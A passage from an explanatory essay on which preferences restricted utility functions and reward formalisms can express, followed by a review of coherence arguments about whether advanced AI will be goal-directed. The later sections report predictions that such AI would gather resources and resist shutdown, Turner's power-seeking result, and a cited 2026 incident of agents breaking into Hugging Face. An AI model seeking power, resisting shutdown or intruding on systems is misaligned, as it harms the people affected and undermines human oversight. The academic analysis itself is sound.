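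| Squares in the goal | MEG for the actual reward | Highest MEG found for a function on states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Reaching a larger goal is generally weaker evidence of trying to reach it, because more policies succeed. This explains most of the fall in the middle column, though the figures rise slightly at the end. The last column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its moves better than the actual reward does. The search for the best function trains a neural network and can miss that function, so its results are lower bounds. With one goal square, it did worse than the actual reward.

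In a second experiment, the agent sometimes acted at random. When 10% of its actions were random, the MEG was 2.4 for the reward the agent was supposed to pursue and 26.1 for the best function found. At 50%, the figures were 0.20 and 2.9. An investigator who tested only the intended reward would therefore have missed most of the pattern in the agent's behaviour.

MEG compares a goal only with random guessing, whereas Orseau and colleagues compare it with devices. So a reactive machine that always moves right would score highly for a utility function that rewards being further to the right, although a one-line rule explains its behaviour equally well. MEG also depends on where the agent goes, so two almost identical policies can have very different scores if their first moves lead them to spend their time in different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing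 the environment and watching how the agent responds might separate real goals from accidental ones, but they leave this to future work.

The measure also doesn't penalise complicated utility functions, although MacDermott and colleagues mention a penalty as an alternative. If the function may depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. For the agent with three steps, all 128 behaviours would have a MEG of 3 × 0.69, or about 2.08. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring how goal-directed a language model is with respect to the text it outputs would not be very insightful. An investigator has to choose other variables that the text might affect, and if the model's real target isn't among them, the score may be misleadingly low.

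## What restricted utility functions gain and what they cannot express

Computer scientists also limit what a utility function may depend on when they design a language for stating preferences or a reward for training an agent. They usually state these restrictions precisely, so we can work out what each one excludes.

### Weights on formulas

Suppose a traveller cares about ten facts about a hotel, such as whether it has a pool. A state settles all ten, so there are 1,024 states, which is too many to value one at a time. Uckelman, Chevaleyre and colleagues (2009), in *Representing Utility Functions via Weighted Goals*, study languages in which people instead attach weights to formulas, which combine basic facts using "and", "or" and "not". The utility of a state M is the sum of the weights of the formulas that are true in it:

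u(M) = Σ wᵢ, summed over every formula φᵢ that is true in M

If "pool and gym" has a weight of 4 and "not noisy" has a weight of 7, a quiet hotel with a pool and a gym is worth 11. A weight of 5 on "pool or gym" adds 5 to every state with at least one of them, whatever the probabilities, so a formula's weight is not its desirability in Jeffrey's sense.

If only single facts can have weights, along with a constant that counts in every state, the language expresses exactly the additive functions, in which each true fact adds the same amount regardless of which other facts are true. Ten facts then require 11 numbers. If every conjunction of facts can also have a weight, the language expresses every utility function on the states. With ten facts, each function then has exactly one set of 1,024 weights.

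To find these weights, we start with the state in which every fact is false, whose utility is the constant. The weight of any other conjunction is the utility of the state in which only its members are true, minus the constant and the weights of all smaller conjunctions of those members. For example, if either glove of a pair is worth 1 alone and the two together are worth 10, the conjunction has a weight of 10 − 1 − 1 = 8. If tickets to two concerts on the same evening are worth 5 each but still only 5 together, the conjunction has a weight of −5. An additive function can't represent the utilities in either example.

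We can also allow conjunctions up to a fixed length. With ten facts, allowing pairs requires 56 weights, and allowing triples requires 176. To see what these limits exclude, consider three facts, which give 8 states that can be strictly ranked in 8! = 40,320 ways.

| Formulas that can have weights | Weights | Rankings that fit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts and a constant | 4 | 96 | 0.24% |
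| Conjunctions of up to two facts as well | 7 | 24,192 | 60% |
| The conjunction of all three as well | 8 | 40,320 | 100% |

Without the triple, the states with an odd number of true facts must have the same total utility as those with an even number. A ranking is impossible only if it places one group's best state above the other group's best, its second-best above the other's second-best, and so on. Allowing pairs therefore removes most of the restrictions that the additive hypothesis places on rankings, and allowing the triple removes the rest.

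Restricting the weights to positive numbers excludes other functions. If we also ban "not", the language expresses exactly the functions that are never negative and never fall when another fact becomes true. If we instead allow "not" but put positive weights only on disjunctions, we can't give a value of 1 to having both gloves and 0 to every other state. Any disjunction about the gloves is true in at least one of the other states, so its positive weight would make that state worth more than 0.

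### The length of a description and the search for the best state

One language may need a much longer description than another to express the same utility function. Suppose a collector wants at least one of ten stamps and doesn't care about having more. A language that allows "or" needs one formula with a weight of 1. A language that allows only conjunctions of stamps, without "not", needs 1,023 weights, each 1 or −1, to cancel the extra value of every further stamp. Allowing "not" reduces this to two weights, a constant 1 and a weight of −1 that applies if the collector has none of the ten.

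Even with "not", conjunctions describe some functions very inefficiently. Uckelman and colleagues prove this for parity, a function whose value depends only on whether the number of true facts is odd or even. For n facts, a formula that mixes "and" and "or" can express parity with at most n² mentions of a fact, but the number of conjunctions required grows at least exponentially in the square root of n. A simplicity prior therefore depends heavily on which of these languages it uses. Between general-purpose programming languages, the difference in length was at most a constant, but here it can grow without limit as we add facts.

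Even if a utility function has a short description, an agent may not be able to find the best state. With an additive function, the agent only has to make each fact with a positive weight true and each fact with a negative weight false. If all weights are positive and the formulas don't contain "not", making everything true is best. But when some pairs of facts can have positive weights and others negative ones, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. With 100 facts, a utility function of this kind has only 5,051 weights, but there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ states. An agent that settles for a fairly good state may still have this utility function, so testing whether it does also requires an assumption about how well the agent can search.

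Uckelman and Endriss (2008), in *Preference Modeling by Weighted Goals with Max Aggregation*, set a state's utility to the largest weight among its true formulas, rather than the sum of their weights. If each of ten stamps has a weight of 1, a collector with any stamps has a utility of 1, whereas addition would give the number of stamps. Under this rule, "or" adds no expressive power, because a weight on "p or q" has the same effect as the same weight on p and on q separately. Conjunctions without "not" express exactly the functions that never fall when another fact becomes true.

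Taking the maximum suits a collector who wants just one stamp, but not a collector who values every stamp separately. If the stamps are worth 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, addition needs ten weights. Taking the maximum needs at least 1,024, because the collections have 1,024 different values and the maximum of a list of weights is always one of those weights.

### Rewards for the current state and action

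Researchers who train agents usually restrict the objective differently, by using Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. No such reward could favour pressing different buttons in the earlier two-room example.

Abel and colleagues also consider a stricter standard, under which the optimal policies must be exactly the acceptable ones. Suppose an agent turns left or right at one junction, reaches the same second junction either way, and turns left or right again. Since the rewards add up, an optimal policy takes a best turn at each junction. If "left then right" and "right then left" are both optimal, left and right must be equally good at both junctions, so "left then left" and "right then right" are optimal too.

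Making exactly the policies in a set optimal is possible with Markov rewards for only 9 of the 15 non-empty sets of these four policies. More sets are possible if acceptable policies only have to be better than the rest, because the acceptable policies can then differ in value. For example, we can accept everything except "right then right" by rewarding a left turn at each junction.

The same problem arises in larger environments. On a grid, the task "always move in the same direction" has four acceptable policies, one for each direction, and no Markov reward ranks these four above all others. The reward for each move would have to depend on which way the agent had moved on other squares.

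Abel and colleagues also give an efficient way to find a suitable reward or prove that none exists. For each policy, they calculate how often the agent will take each action in each state, giving later visits less weight. The policy's value is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding unknown reward, so a preference for one policy over another becomes a linear inequality. Linear programming then solves all the inequalities together.

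This can be done by comparing the acceptable policies only with each other and with policies that differ from one of them by a single action. On the 10-by-10 grid, each acceptable policy has 300 such neighbours, out of about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ policies. The method assumes that rewards can be any real numbers. If they must come from a short list, a version of the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems above.

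To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every environment, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and the share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. But people don't choose tasks at random, so this share doesn't tell us how often a designer will want a task that Markov rewards can't express.

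### How much history the reward can depend on

These difficulties mostly disappear if only one policy is acceptable. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that for any policy that is not random and depends only on the current state, some Markov reward makes it optimal. The single-step action-matching function is such a reward, because it then needs only the current state to check whether an action matches the policy. An observer who knows only the agent's move on each square of the grid therefore can't rule out that the agent maximizes a Markov reward.

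The restriction does exclude some behaviour that depends on the past. Suppose an agent acts four times, choosing between two actions each time, and receives one of two observations at random before each action except the first. Its actions don't affect the observations, and the reward ignores its earlier actions. If the reward depends only on the current action, the only behaviours that can be uniquely optimal are always taking the first action and always taking the second. If the reward can depend on more observations, more behaviours can be uniquely optimal.

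| What the reward depends on, besides the current action | Situations it distinguishes | Behaviours that can be uniquely optimal | Share of all behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 | 0.006% |
| Latest observation | 3 | 8 | 0.02% |
| Last two observations | 7 | 128 | 0.4% |
| All observations so far | 15 | 32,768 | 100% |

Each extra observation lets a designer specify more tasks, but the claim that an agent maximizes such a reward excludes fewer behaviours. In the last row, the claim excludes none, as with utility functions on whole histories. The table counts only unique optima because a reward that is always 0 makes every behaviour optimal.

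Whether a reward is Markov also depends on how we describe the states. In the two-room example, if we split "room 2" into "room 2 after pressing A in room 1" and "room 2 after pressing B in room 1", a Markov reward can favour pressing different buttons in the two rooms. Splitting "home" into two outcomes for Maurice works the same way. If each state includes the whole history, every reward is Markov, so the restriction excludes nothing.

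### Bowling's axioms for rewards

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis claims that we can think of every goal as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward. If this is true, an agent that could learn to maximize any reward could learn to achieve any goal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling and colleagues work out which preferences the hypothesis holds for. Their agent has preferences over probability distributions on finite histories.

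If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, some utility function on histories represents them. The reward hypothesis then follows trivially if rewards can depend on the whole history, because we can reward each step with the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far. But an agent or its trainer would have to remember the whole history to calculate this reward.

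Bowling and colleagues add an axiom called Temporal γ-Indifference to get a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action. If the agent prefers future A to future B, the axiom requires its preference for "t, then A" over "t, then B" to be γ(t) times as strong, where t is a single step. The discount γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and can depend on t but not on the futures. A value of 0 means that nothing after t matters.

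The axiom can be stated using lotteries, so it can refer to strength of preference without presupposing utilities. Suppose γ(t) is 1, and a fair coin will decide between a wonderful holiday and a dull one. One of the holidays will start with a day at the airport. The axiom requires the agent not to care which one, because its chance of spending that day at the airport is one half either way.

Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ such that expected utility represents the preferences and, for every step t and every history h that might follow it:

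u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The preference for pressing different buttons violates the new axiom. The agent wants to press B in room 2 if it pressed A in room 1, and A if it pressed B. Since γ(t) can't be negative, an earlier step can weaken or remove a preference between two futures but can't reverse it.

Goals with a constraint can break the older axioms instead. Suppose a taxi should earn as much as possible while keeping its expected energy use to at most 1 unit, and plans that exceed this limit are worse than plans that don't.

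| Plan | Earnings | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Short trip | 5 | 1 |
| Long trip | 10 | 2 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 |

The short trip is better than the long trip, which uses too much energy. The preference reverses when each trip is instead one outcome of a coin toss, with staying parked as the other. Both tosses keep to the energy limit on average, and the toss with the long trip has expected earnings of 5 rather than 2.5, so it is better. This reversal violates Independence. The preferences also violate Continuity. Staying parked ranks between the short and long trips, but no mixture of the two trips is exactly as good as staying parked, because any chance of the long trip takes expected energy use above 1.

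A reader could conclude that rewards are too limited to express the taxi's goal, or that the goal is a poor statement of what the owner wants. If the battery holds only 1 unit, the long trip fails whether or not a coin toss selected it, so the constraint should apply to each trip and not to the average. The axioms don't determine which conclusion is right, but they show what someone must defend to keep the goal.

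Bowling and colleagues also discuss aversion to variance. Suppose an agent receives a random reward of 0 or 1 and then chooses another reward of 0 or 1. If it values a policy at the mean of its total reward minus 3 times the variance, it should choose whichever amount it didn't receive, because the total is then always 1 and the policy's value is 1. Choosing 1 regardless gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a value of 0.75. The best policy requires remembering the first reward, so they attribute the problem to the new axiom and suggest including that reward in the state.

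This makes the right policy optimal, but it doesn't reproduce the agent's whole ranking, because the agent also violates Independence. It prefers a certain 1 to a certain 0. If we mix each with an equal chance of 0, the first becomes a coin toss between 0 and 1, and the second remains a certain 0. The agent now prefers the second, because the coin toss has a value of 0.5 − 3 × 0.25 = −0.25. It would therefore accept a small certain loss to avoid a gamble that can't leave it worse off. In this case, it seems right for a theory to exclude the preference.

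### Several objectives, risk and what is possible

Skalse and Abate treat a task as a ranking of all policies, not just a choice of the best one. Training seldom finds the best policy in complicated environments, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training might produce. By this standard, Markov rewards can't express most tasks of the kinds Skalse and Abate study.

One kind has several reward functions and a rule for combining them. A designer might want to maximize safety and use speed only to break ties, or to maximize whichever of the two is lower. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the resulting ranking only if some weighted sum of the separate rewards does so. For example, suppose one policy scores 4 for safety and 0 for speed, a second scores 0 and 4, and a third scores 2 and 2. The third policy is best if each policy is judged by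 its lower score. But under any weighted sum, the third policy's total is the average of the other two policies' totals, so it can't beat both.

The kidney coin toss was a problem for expected utility for the same reason. Skalse and Abate compare their result to the economist John Harsanyi's theorem that if a group is indifferent whenever all its members are, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs.

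Markov rewards also cannot express some risk-averse preferences. An agent might reasonably prefer a certain total reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, which averages 5.5. Economists would represent this preference by applying a curved function to the total, such as the square root, which makes the certain reward worth 2.24 and the gamble worth 1.66. But when the discount factor is at least 0.5 per step, two Markov rewards that rank every possible sequence of states and actions identically have totals that differ only in zero point and unit. The square root preserves the ranking but changes more than the zero point and unit, so no new Markov reward can have a total equal to the square root of the old one.

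The square root makes each additional unit of reward worth less than the one before. If an agent has already accumulated 4, another unit adds 0.24, but if it has accumulated nothing, the first unit adds 1. A Markov reward must be the same for the same action in the same state, whatever the agent has accumulated so far. The result assumes that any state can follow any other. If each state can be reached by only one path, the state determines the history, and a new reward can transform the totals in any way. Skalse and Abate object that designing this reward would take detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the reward would not induce the same behaviour in a different environment.

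The remaining kind, modal tasks, concern what is possible as well as what happens. For example, "always be able to return to the start" requires only that the agent could return, whether or not it does. Suppose jumping off a ledge leads to a lower room that has a ladder back up in one building but not in another. The task allows the agent to jump only in the building with the ladder. For either building alone, we can write a suitable reward by listing the places from which the agent could return. No single reward works in both, because the reward for jumping off the ledge has to be the same with or without the ladder.

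A theory that assigns utilities to propositions can give "I can return to the start" its own utility, and the agent can use its beliefs about ladders to work out whether the proposition is true. Skalse and Abate suggest that modal tasks would make agents more robust. An agent trained in an inaccurate simulation might come too close to danger if it has learned only to avoid dangerous states. It might be safer if it has learned to avoid states from which it could quickly reach a dangerous one.

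### Comparing seventeen ways to state an objective

A designer who finds Markov rewards too limited has many alternatives. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani and colleagues compare 17 of them in all 289 ordered pairs. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The policies they consider may be random but can depend only on the current state.

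Some formalisms can express everything that others can, but many pairs have no winner. The table gives one limit of each of five formalisms.

| Formalism | How it scores a policy | An objective it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Expected discounted sum of rewards | Reach the goal eventually, however late |
| Limit-average reward | Average reward per step in the long run | Do well in the first few steps |
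| Linear temporal logic | Probability that the history satisfies a formula | Rank three certain histories strictly |
| Utility on whole histories | Expected utility | Make an event at least 50% likely, with no credit for more |
| Numbers assigned to policies | Directly | Put safety first and use speed only to break ties, in some environments |

Suppose an agent leaves its starting room with probability 0.001 at each step. It will almost certainly leave eventually, so the objective "leave eventually" ranks this policy as high as leaving immediately and far above never leaving. If the agent instead gets a reward of 1 for leaving, and each step counts for 0.9 times the one before, its expected total is about 0.01, and this total approaches 0 as the probability of leaving does. The expected total for every Markov reward changes smoothly in this way, so none can place a sharp boundary between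 a tiny probability of leaving and none at all. Linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "the agent eventually leaves", can. But a formula in this logic is either satisfied by a history or not, so it can't rank three histories as good, better and best when each is certain to occur.

The last row shows that some preferences can't be expressed even if any policy can be assigned any number. Under "safety first", each level of safety would need its own range of numbers to fit all the speeds possible at that level. If safety can vary continuously, there are too many levels for each to have a separate range on the number line. However, this formalism can distinguish policies that differ only in states the agent never reaches, which many of the others can't.

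A restriction on utility functions can easily end up ruling nothing out. Suppose we score each history by applying a function to its total Markov reward, such as the square root for risk aversion. If the function can be anything, this is as expressive as assigning any utility to any history. For example, suppose action A has a reward of 1, action B has a reward of 2, and each step counts a tenth as much as the one before. The history A, B, B, A then has a total of 1.221, whose digits match its actions in order. Because the total identifies the history, a function of it can assign that history any value. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that a result like this may have little practical significance, and propose studying narrower classes, such as continuous or increasing functions. In this example, an increasing function could never rank a history that starts with A above one that starts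 with B.

They suspect that nobody can efficiently optimize the most expressive formalisms in general, but did not measure how hard each one is to optimize. Most methods for learning objectives from human feedback still assume a Markov reward. If someone wants the agent to press different buttons in the two rooms, Abel and colleagues' algorithm will report that no Markov reward can express this, whereas a best-fit method will return a reward anyway.

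## Whether coherence arguments predict how advanced AI will behave

Developers choose the reward they train an AI system on, but they can't be sure what preferences it will end up with. Some researchers have therefore tried to predict those preferences from the system's competence alone. They argue that a capable agent won't let others exploit it, and that only an agent that maximizes expected utility is certain to avoid exploitation. Researchers call these coherence arguments.

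### The money pump

AI Impacts gives the example of an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. If the agent has an apple, it will pay a little, say a penny, to exchange it for a quince, another penny to exchange the quince for a pear, and a third to get an apple back. It then has what it started with and is 3 pence poorer. A trader can repeat the cycle until the agent has no money left. Philosophers call this a money pump, and an agent is exploitable if its preferences would lead it through a series of trades to a guaranteed loss.

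Stephen Omohundro applied this idea to AI in 2007 and 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it further. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reconstructs the argument from three premises, while noting that Yudkowsky's own views are more nuanced:

- **Exploitability:** an agent that violates any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms is exploitable.
- **Avoidance:** advanced AI will not be exploitable.
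- **Informativeness:** knowing that an AI behaves as if it maximizes expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

Exploitability and Avoidance together imply that advanced AI will behave as if it maximizes expected utility. Informativeness makes this conclusion useful. The usual prediction is that such an AI will pursue goals, and so will gather resources and resist being switched off, since both help with almost any goal.

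### Shah's reply

Shah's 2018 reply accepts that capable agents will look like expected utility maximizers and denies that this tells us much. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Every behaviour maximizes some utility function.
2. Not every behaviour is goal-directed.
3. So the fact that an agent maximizes some utility function does not imply that it is goal-directed.

The action-matching function establishes the first premise. For the second, Shah relies on an intuitive sense of "goal-directed" and on examples, such as a robot whose motors are controlled by a random number generator. The robot twitches but does nothing to ensure it can twitch tomorrow. If it breaks down, we can say it was maximizing a utility function that assigned 1 to breaking down at that moment. Shah also points out that Omohundro's paper defines an AI as a system with goals, so it argues from goals to utility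 functions, and we can't reverse the argument.

Shah similarly argues that a slightly wrong utility function need not be disastrous. For example, a function might assign 1 to good histories and 0 to bad ones, but mistakenly assign 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. The worst result of this error is a sore toe. The fear of disaster makes sense for functions that get a general concept wrong, such as whether people care about their experiences being real.

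Utilities on histories also make the money pump harmless, because an agent might like going round in circles. To see what would rule this out, suppose an agent has an apple and gets three offers to swap whatever fruit it has for a penny, first for a quince, then for a pear, then for an apple. It can accept or refuse each offer, so there are 8 patterns of behaviour.

| What the utility function may depend on | Patterns that can be optimal |
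|---|---|
| The whole history | 8 |
| The final fruit and the money spent | 8 |
| The final fruit and the money spent, with less spending always better | 3 |
| Only the money spent, with less spending always better | 1 |

Restricting utility to the final state rules out nothing by itself, because a utility function can rank "an apple and 3 pence poorer" above every other outcome. If the agent also prefers to keep its money, it can only refuse every trade, buy just the quince or buy just the pear. The money pump therefore depends on an assumption about what the agent wants. When a reader suggested that Yudkowsky had always meant utilities on states of the world, Shah replied that this was an intuition and not part of the theorem. He also doubted that this restriction would be enough unless the states included only features that people care about.

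### Fernandez, Grace and Kosoy

Ronny Fernandez grants that Shah's argument is technically sound but thinks it leaves out a connection between utility and goals. As with Dennett's intentional stance, modelling a system as a maximizer is only sometimes useful. It doesn't help with the twitching robot, because a program that repeatedly prints "twitch" is shorter and predicts the robot just as well. Fernandez proposes that a system is goal-directed when treating it as a maximizer is the best way to predict it. We would then expect the system to protect itself and seek computing power, because we would do so if we had its goal.

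Shah objected that the best model available to us may describe a system as having goals only because we don't understand it. Some of his relatives understand their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want things, but that doesn't mean the laptops might take over. One reply was that a mouse has goals too, and that the danger depends on how powerful an optimizer the best model describes. Another commenter objected that to apply the test to a proposed AI, we would have to work out how it behaves, and by then we could check directly whether it would deceive us. Fernandez thinks that most systems more intelligent than us will pass the test, but didn't argue for this in the post. Without that argument, the proposal defines goal-directed systems but doesn't show whether advanced AI will be one.

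Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, objects that Shah's argument addresses what coherence logically implies, not what it makes probable. Coherence can make some behaviours more likely without ruling any out. Grace also argues that an agent isn't coherent just because an observer can find a utility function that fits its behaviour, since the agent may have real preferences that conflict. For example, two couples might be sitting in parked cars, one enjoying the view and the other unable to agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are stationary, but we would expect the second to drive off once the couple settles the argument.

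Grace gives the example of an AI assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week, can't attend the morning classes, and would have been better off with the original membership. Some utility function ranks this sequence first. But if the assistant really wants its owner to have money and a good membership, it has a reason to change how it weighs one against the other.

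Grace expects such changes to make an agent less conflicted but otherwise leave it much the same. An agent that is unsure whether a red ball is worth 10 or 15 blue ones will probably settle on about 12, and is very unlikely to start wanting something unrelated. It will also waste less, since it will no longer buy a red ball for 15 blue ones and sell it for 10. An agent that wastes less pushes the world more consistently in one direction, which is roughly what Shah means by goal-directed.

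Coherence arguments have some predictive value, but only for agents that already have suitable preferences. Grace concedes that an agent that values a red ball at 15 blue ones on Tuesdays and 10 on other days has no internal conflict. Its owner might still change it, for instance if the owner would never give more than 13 blue balls for a red one. AI Impacts adds that an agent will reform itself only if it can detect the inconsistency, risks losing enough to care, treats the loss as a reason to change, and can alter its preferences. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and notes that humans still make Allais's choices.

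Kosoy accepts Shah's main point but thinks Yudkowsky was making a different claim, that any goal-directed agent must maximize expected utility, so expected utility is the right mathematical model for such agents. Kosoy agrees that this claim has little content unless we restrict the utility functions, and concludes that researchers should look for better assumptions. Kosoy rejects the idea that we should avoid building goal-directed AI, because protecting the world from dangerous AI might require long and sophisticated plans, and an agent that can make such plans is almost by definition goal-directed.

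Shah answered that he no longer thought, if he ever had, that we should give up goal-directed AI altogether. He also now thought it more likely that reinforcement learning would produce very capable systems with goals. But he still thought that a system could plan without pursuing goals of its own, as Google Maps does when it finds a route for a driver. Kosoy replied that Google Maps works only within a model that people gave it, whereas a generally intelligent system would have to build its own. Kosoy added that people who carry out a plan they can't understand effectively become an extension of the AI.

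### Thornley's objection

In 2023 Elliott Thornley challenged an earlier step of the argument, the claim that agents must maximize expected utility to avoid exploitation. Researchers often attributed this claim to "coherence theorems", but Thornley argued that no theorem proves it. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker establish which preferences an expected utility formula can represent, and don't address exploitation. Dutch book arguments do show that some agents will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they only constrain an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, which are worse than some alternative in at least one respect and better in none, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

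Shah replied with a short proof that an agent immune to money pumps can't have a certain kind of cyclic preferences. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that an agent can avoid cycles and still not maximize expected utility, for example because its preferences violate Completeness.

Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference after the dollar is added, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete. A trader might offer to swap the agent's egg for the album, and then to swap the egg back for the album if the agent also pays a dollar. Neither trade goes against the agent's preferences, but if it accepts both, it ends up with the same egg and one dollar less.

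Thornley's solution is a rule that an agent should never choose an option strictly worse than one it previously turned down. An agent that has given up the egg will therefore keep the album. Thornley also proves that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences, if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers. Suppose the rule forbids D, because the agent turned down something better, and leaves only C. This would be a problem only if the agent strictly preferred D to C. But then C would also be worse than what the agent turned down, and an agent that looked ahead would not have reached this choice.

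The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who has defended money-pump arguments for all four axioms, replied that the agent has no reason to follow the rule. Once the agent has given up the egg, it can only choose between the album and the egg minus a dollar, and it doesn't prefer either one to the other. He assumes that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still get. Thornley answered that he was predicting what AI systems will do, whatever rationality requires, and that a system with a good memory could easily follow the rule.

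Other critics thought that incompleteness might not last. Each time the agent turns something down, the rule makes it act as if it had one more preference, so the gaps in its preferences might gradually close. Thornley agreed but thought this could take a very long time or never happen. One commenter noted that an agent might have to think for 100 times as long to close its gaps carefully, and that closing them arbitrarily could make its preferences intransitive. By the earlier counts, an agent that tossed a coin to settle each of the ten comparisons between five options would end up with a cycle about 88% of the time.

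Thornley denies that unexploitable agents have to maximize expected utility, and Shah denies that maximizing it implies having goals, so either objection would stand even if the other failed. Shah also holds that every agent maximizes some utility function, while Thornley describes an agent that maximizes none defined on eggs, albums and dollars. These claims are compatible because a utility function on histories can represent Thornley's agent, since a history records what the agent turned down.

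Thornley acknowledges this when he explains how to observe a preferential gap. Suppose an agent chooses the egg over the album, later swaps the egg for the album, and then refuses to swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. If the first two choices show that it strictly prefers neither, the refusal shows that it isn't indifferent between them. But this inference works only if we already know that the agent cares about what it ends up with and not about the order of the trades.

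### Whether advanced AI would avoid exploitation

Bales rejects all three premises. Against Exploitability, he focuses on Continuity, for which nobody has found a money pump. The closest argument concerns an agent that would pay a penny to avoid any risk of some terrible result, however small. The agent gets something for its penny each time, though its choices may seem strange. Bales is less persuaded by Thornley's case against Completeness, and suspects that a money-pump argument for that axiom succeeds if the aim is only to model an AI's behaviour.

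Avoidance is more plausible. Developers will work hard to make AI competent, the market will favour the most capable systems, and AI will help to improve its successors. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, these pressures should make AI less exploitable. But Bales points out that successful institutions are often exploitable. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. If they form a company board that decides by majority vote, the board has cyclic preferences even though none of its members do. Many boards vote this way, so either being exploitable does them little harm or voting has benefits that outweigh the harm.

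An agent loses nothing from an inconsistency that nobody exploits. To exploit one deliberately, someone would have to know about the agent's preferences and have the right goods to trade. Satisfying the axioms also gives little protection against fraud, threats or people who understand the stock market better. Developers might do more for an AI by teaching it about finance than by making its preferences consistent. Consistency also takes a great deal of computation. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a serious drawback of the classical picture is that agents would need unlimited computing power to update their beliefs exactly and search every possible course of events.

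Bales therefore expects pressure towards rough consistency, mainly in situations an AI often encounters or where exploitation is a serious risk. This is close to Grace's conclusion. The fruit cycle would probably disappear from an AI that trades fruit every day, but an inconsistency about eggs and wedding albums might last indefinitely.

On Informativeness, Bales agrees with Shah that even a utility function on future states may be harmless if it is easy to satisfy. He suggests that the worrying ones have a broad scope, such as a function that adds 1 for every chess game the AI wins, wherever and whenever it wins. No number of wins is enough for such an AI, so it could always use more resources. But we would already need to know a lot about an AI's goals to know that it has a utility function like this, and Bales suspects that this knowledge might tell us more than the expected utility model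 does.

### Why an AI would care about future states

Steven Byrnes divides the case for dangerous AI into two claims. The first is that the AI will care about outcomes, and the argument has to explain why it would. The second is that a highly competent AI that cares about outcomes will seek power and resources. On this view, Shah showed only that the second claim is not enough without the first. Byrnes strongly expects powerful AI to care almost entirely about outcomes, but he thinks the lack of a proof leaves an important opening for alignment research.

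Byrnes illustrates the gap with a class of teenagers who trade in a pretend stock market. None wants to finish with the most fake money, but they all enjoy making prices match their favourite silly numbers, so the market is full of easy profits that nobody takes. A critic replied that these students would soon run out of money, leaving the market to those who trade consistently. That is true if some students want money, but Byrnes's example assumes that none do.

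The disagreement between Thornley and Gustafsson has the same source. Because Gustafsson's agent can no longer get the options it turned down, it ignores them, while Thornley's agent lets the past affect its choice. Showing that advanced AI will care only about the future would therefore fill the gap that Shah identified and undermine Thornley's rule.

Simplicity is one possible reason to expect advanced AI to have goals about future states. Shah grants that an AI with an explicit utility function in its code will probably be goal-directed, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple. But a simplicity prior also favours simple functions that only reward particular actions, such as always taking the first action on a list, so it doesn't single out functions about future states.

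We could instead ask what most utility functions recommend. Alex Turner proved that if each state gets an independent random reward, then for most reward functions a sufficiently farsighted agent does best by steering towards parts of the future that offer more final states. Suppose the left door leads to a room with three buttons that do nothing, and the right door leads to a room with three buttons that each bring about a different result. Three of the four possible final states are behind the right door, so a random utility function on final states favours that door with probability 3/4. But there are six possible histories, three through each door, because a history also includes which useless button the agent pressed. A random utility function on histories therefore favours the right door with probability 1/2. Turner's result shows how much follows if an AI cares about states, but not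 whether it will care about them. Turner also notes that people don't choose rewards at random.

Training gives a better reason to expect coherent behavior. In 2026, Yudkowsky called Shah's objection a failure to track the original argument. He argued that if training grades an AI on its results, it penalizes strategies that go round in circles, and so removes preferences for histories full of pointless trades. He cited the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, arguing that agents with arbitrary preferences about each step would have been too incoherent to manage it. Byrnes accepted the argument from training as a valid way to fill the gap. He added that developers already train on results when they use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a system earns a reward if an automatic check confirms its answer. But he regards the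 argument as a prediction about what developers will do, and thinks calling it a coherence argument is misleading.

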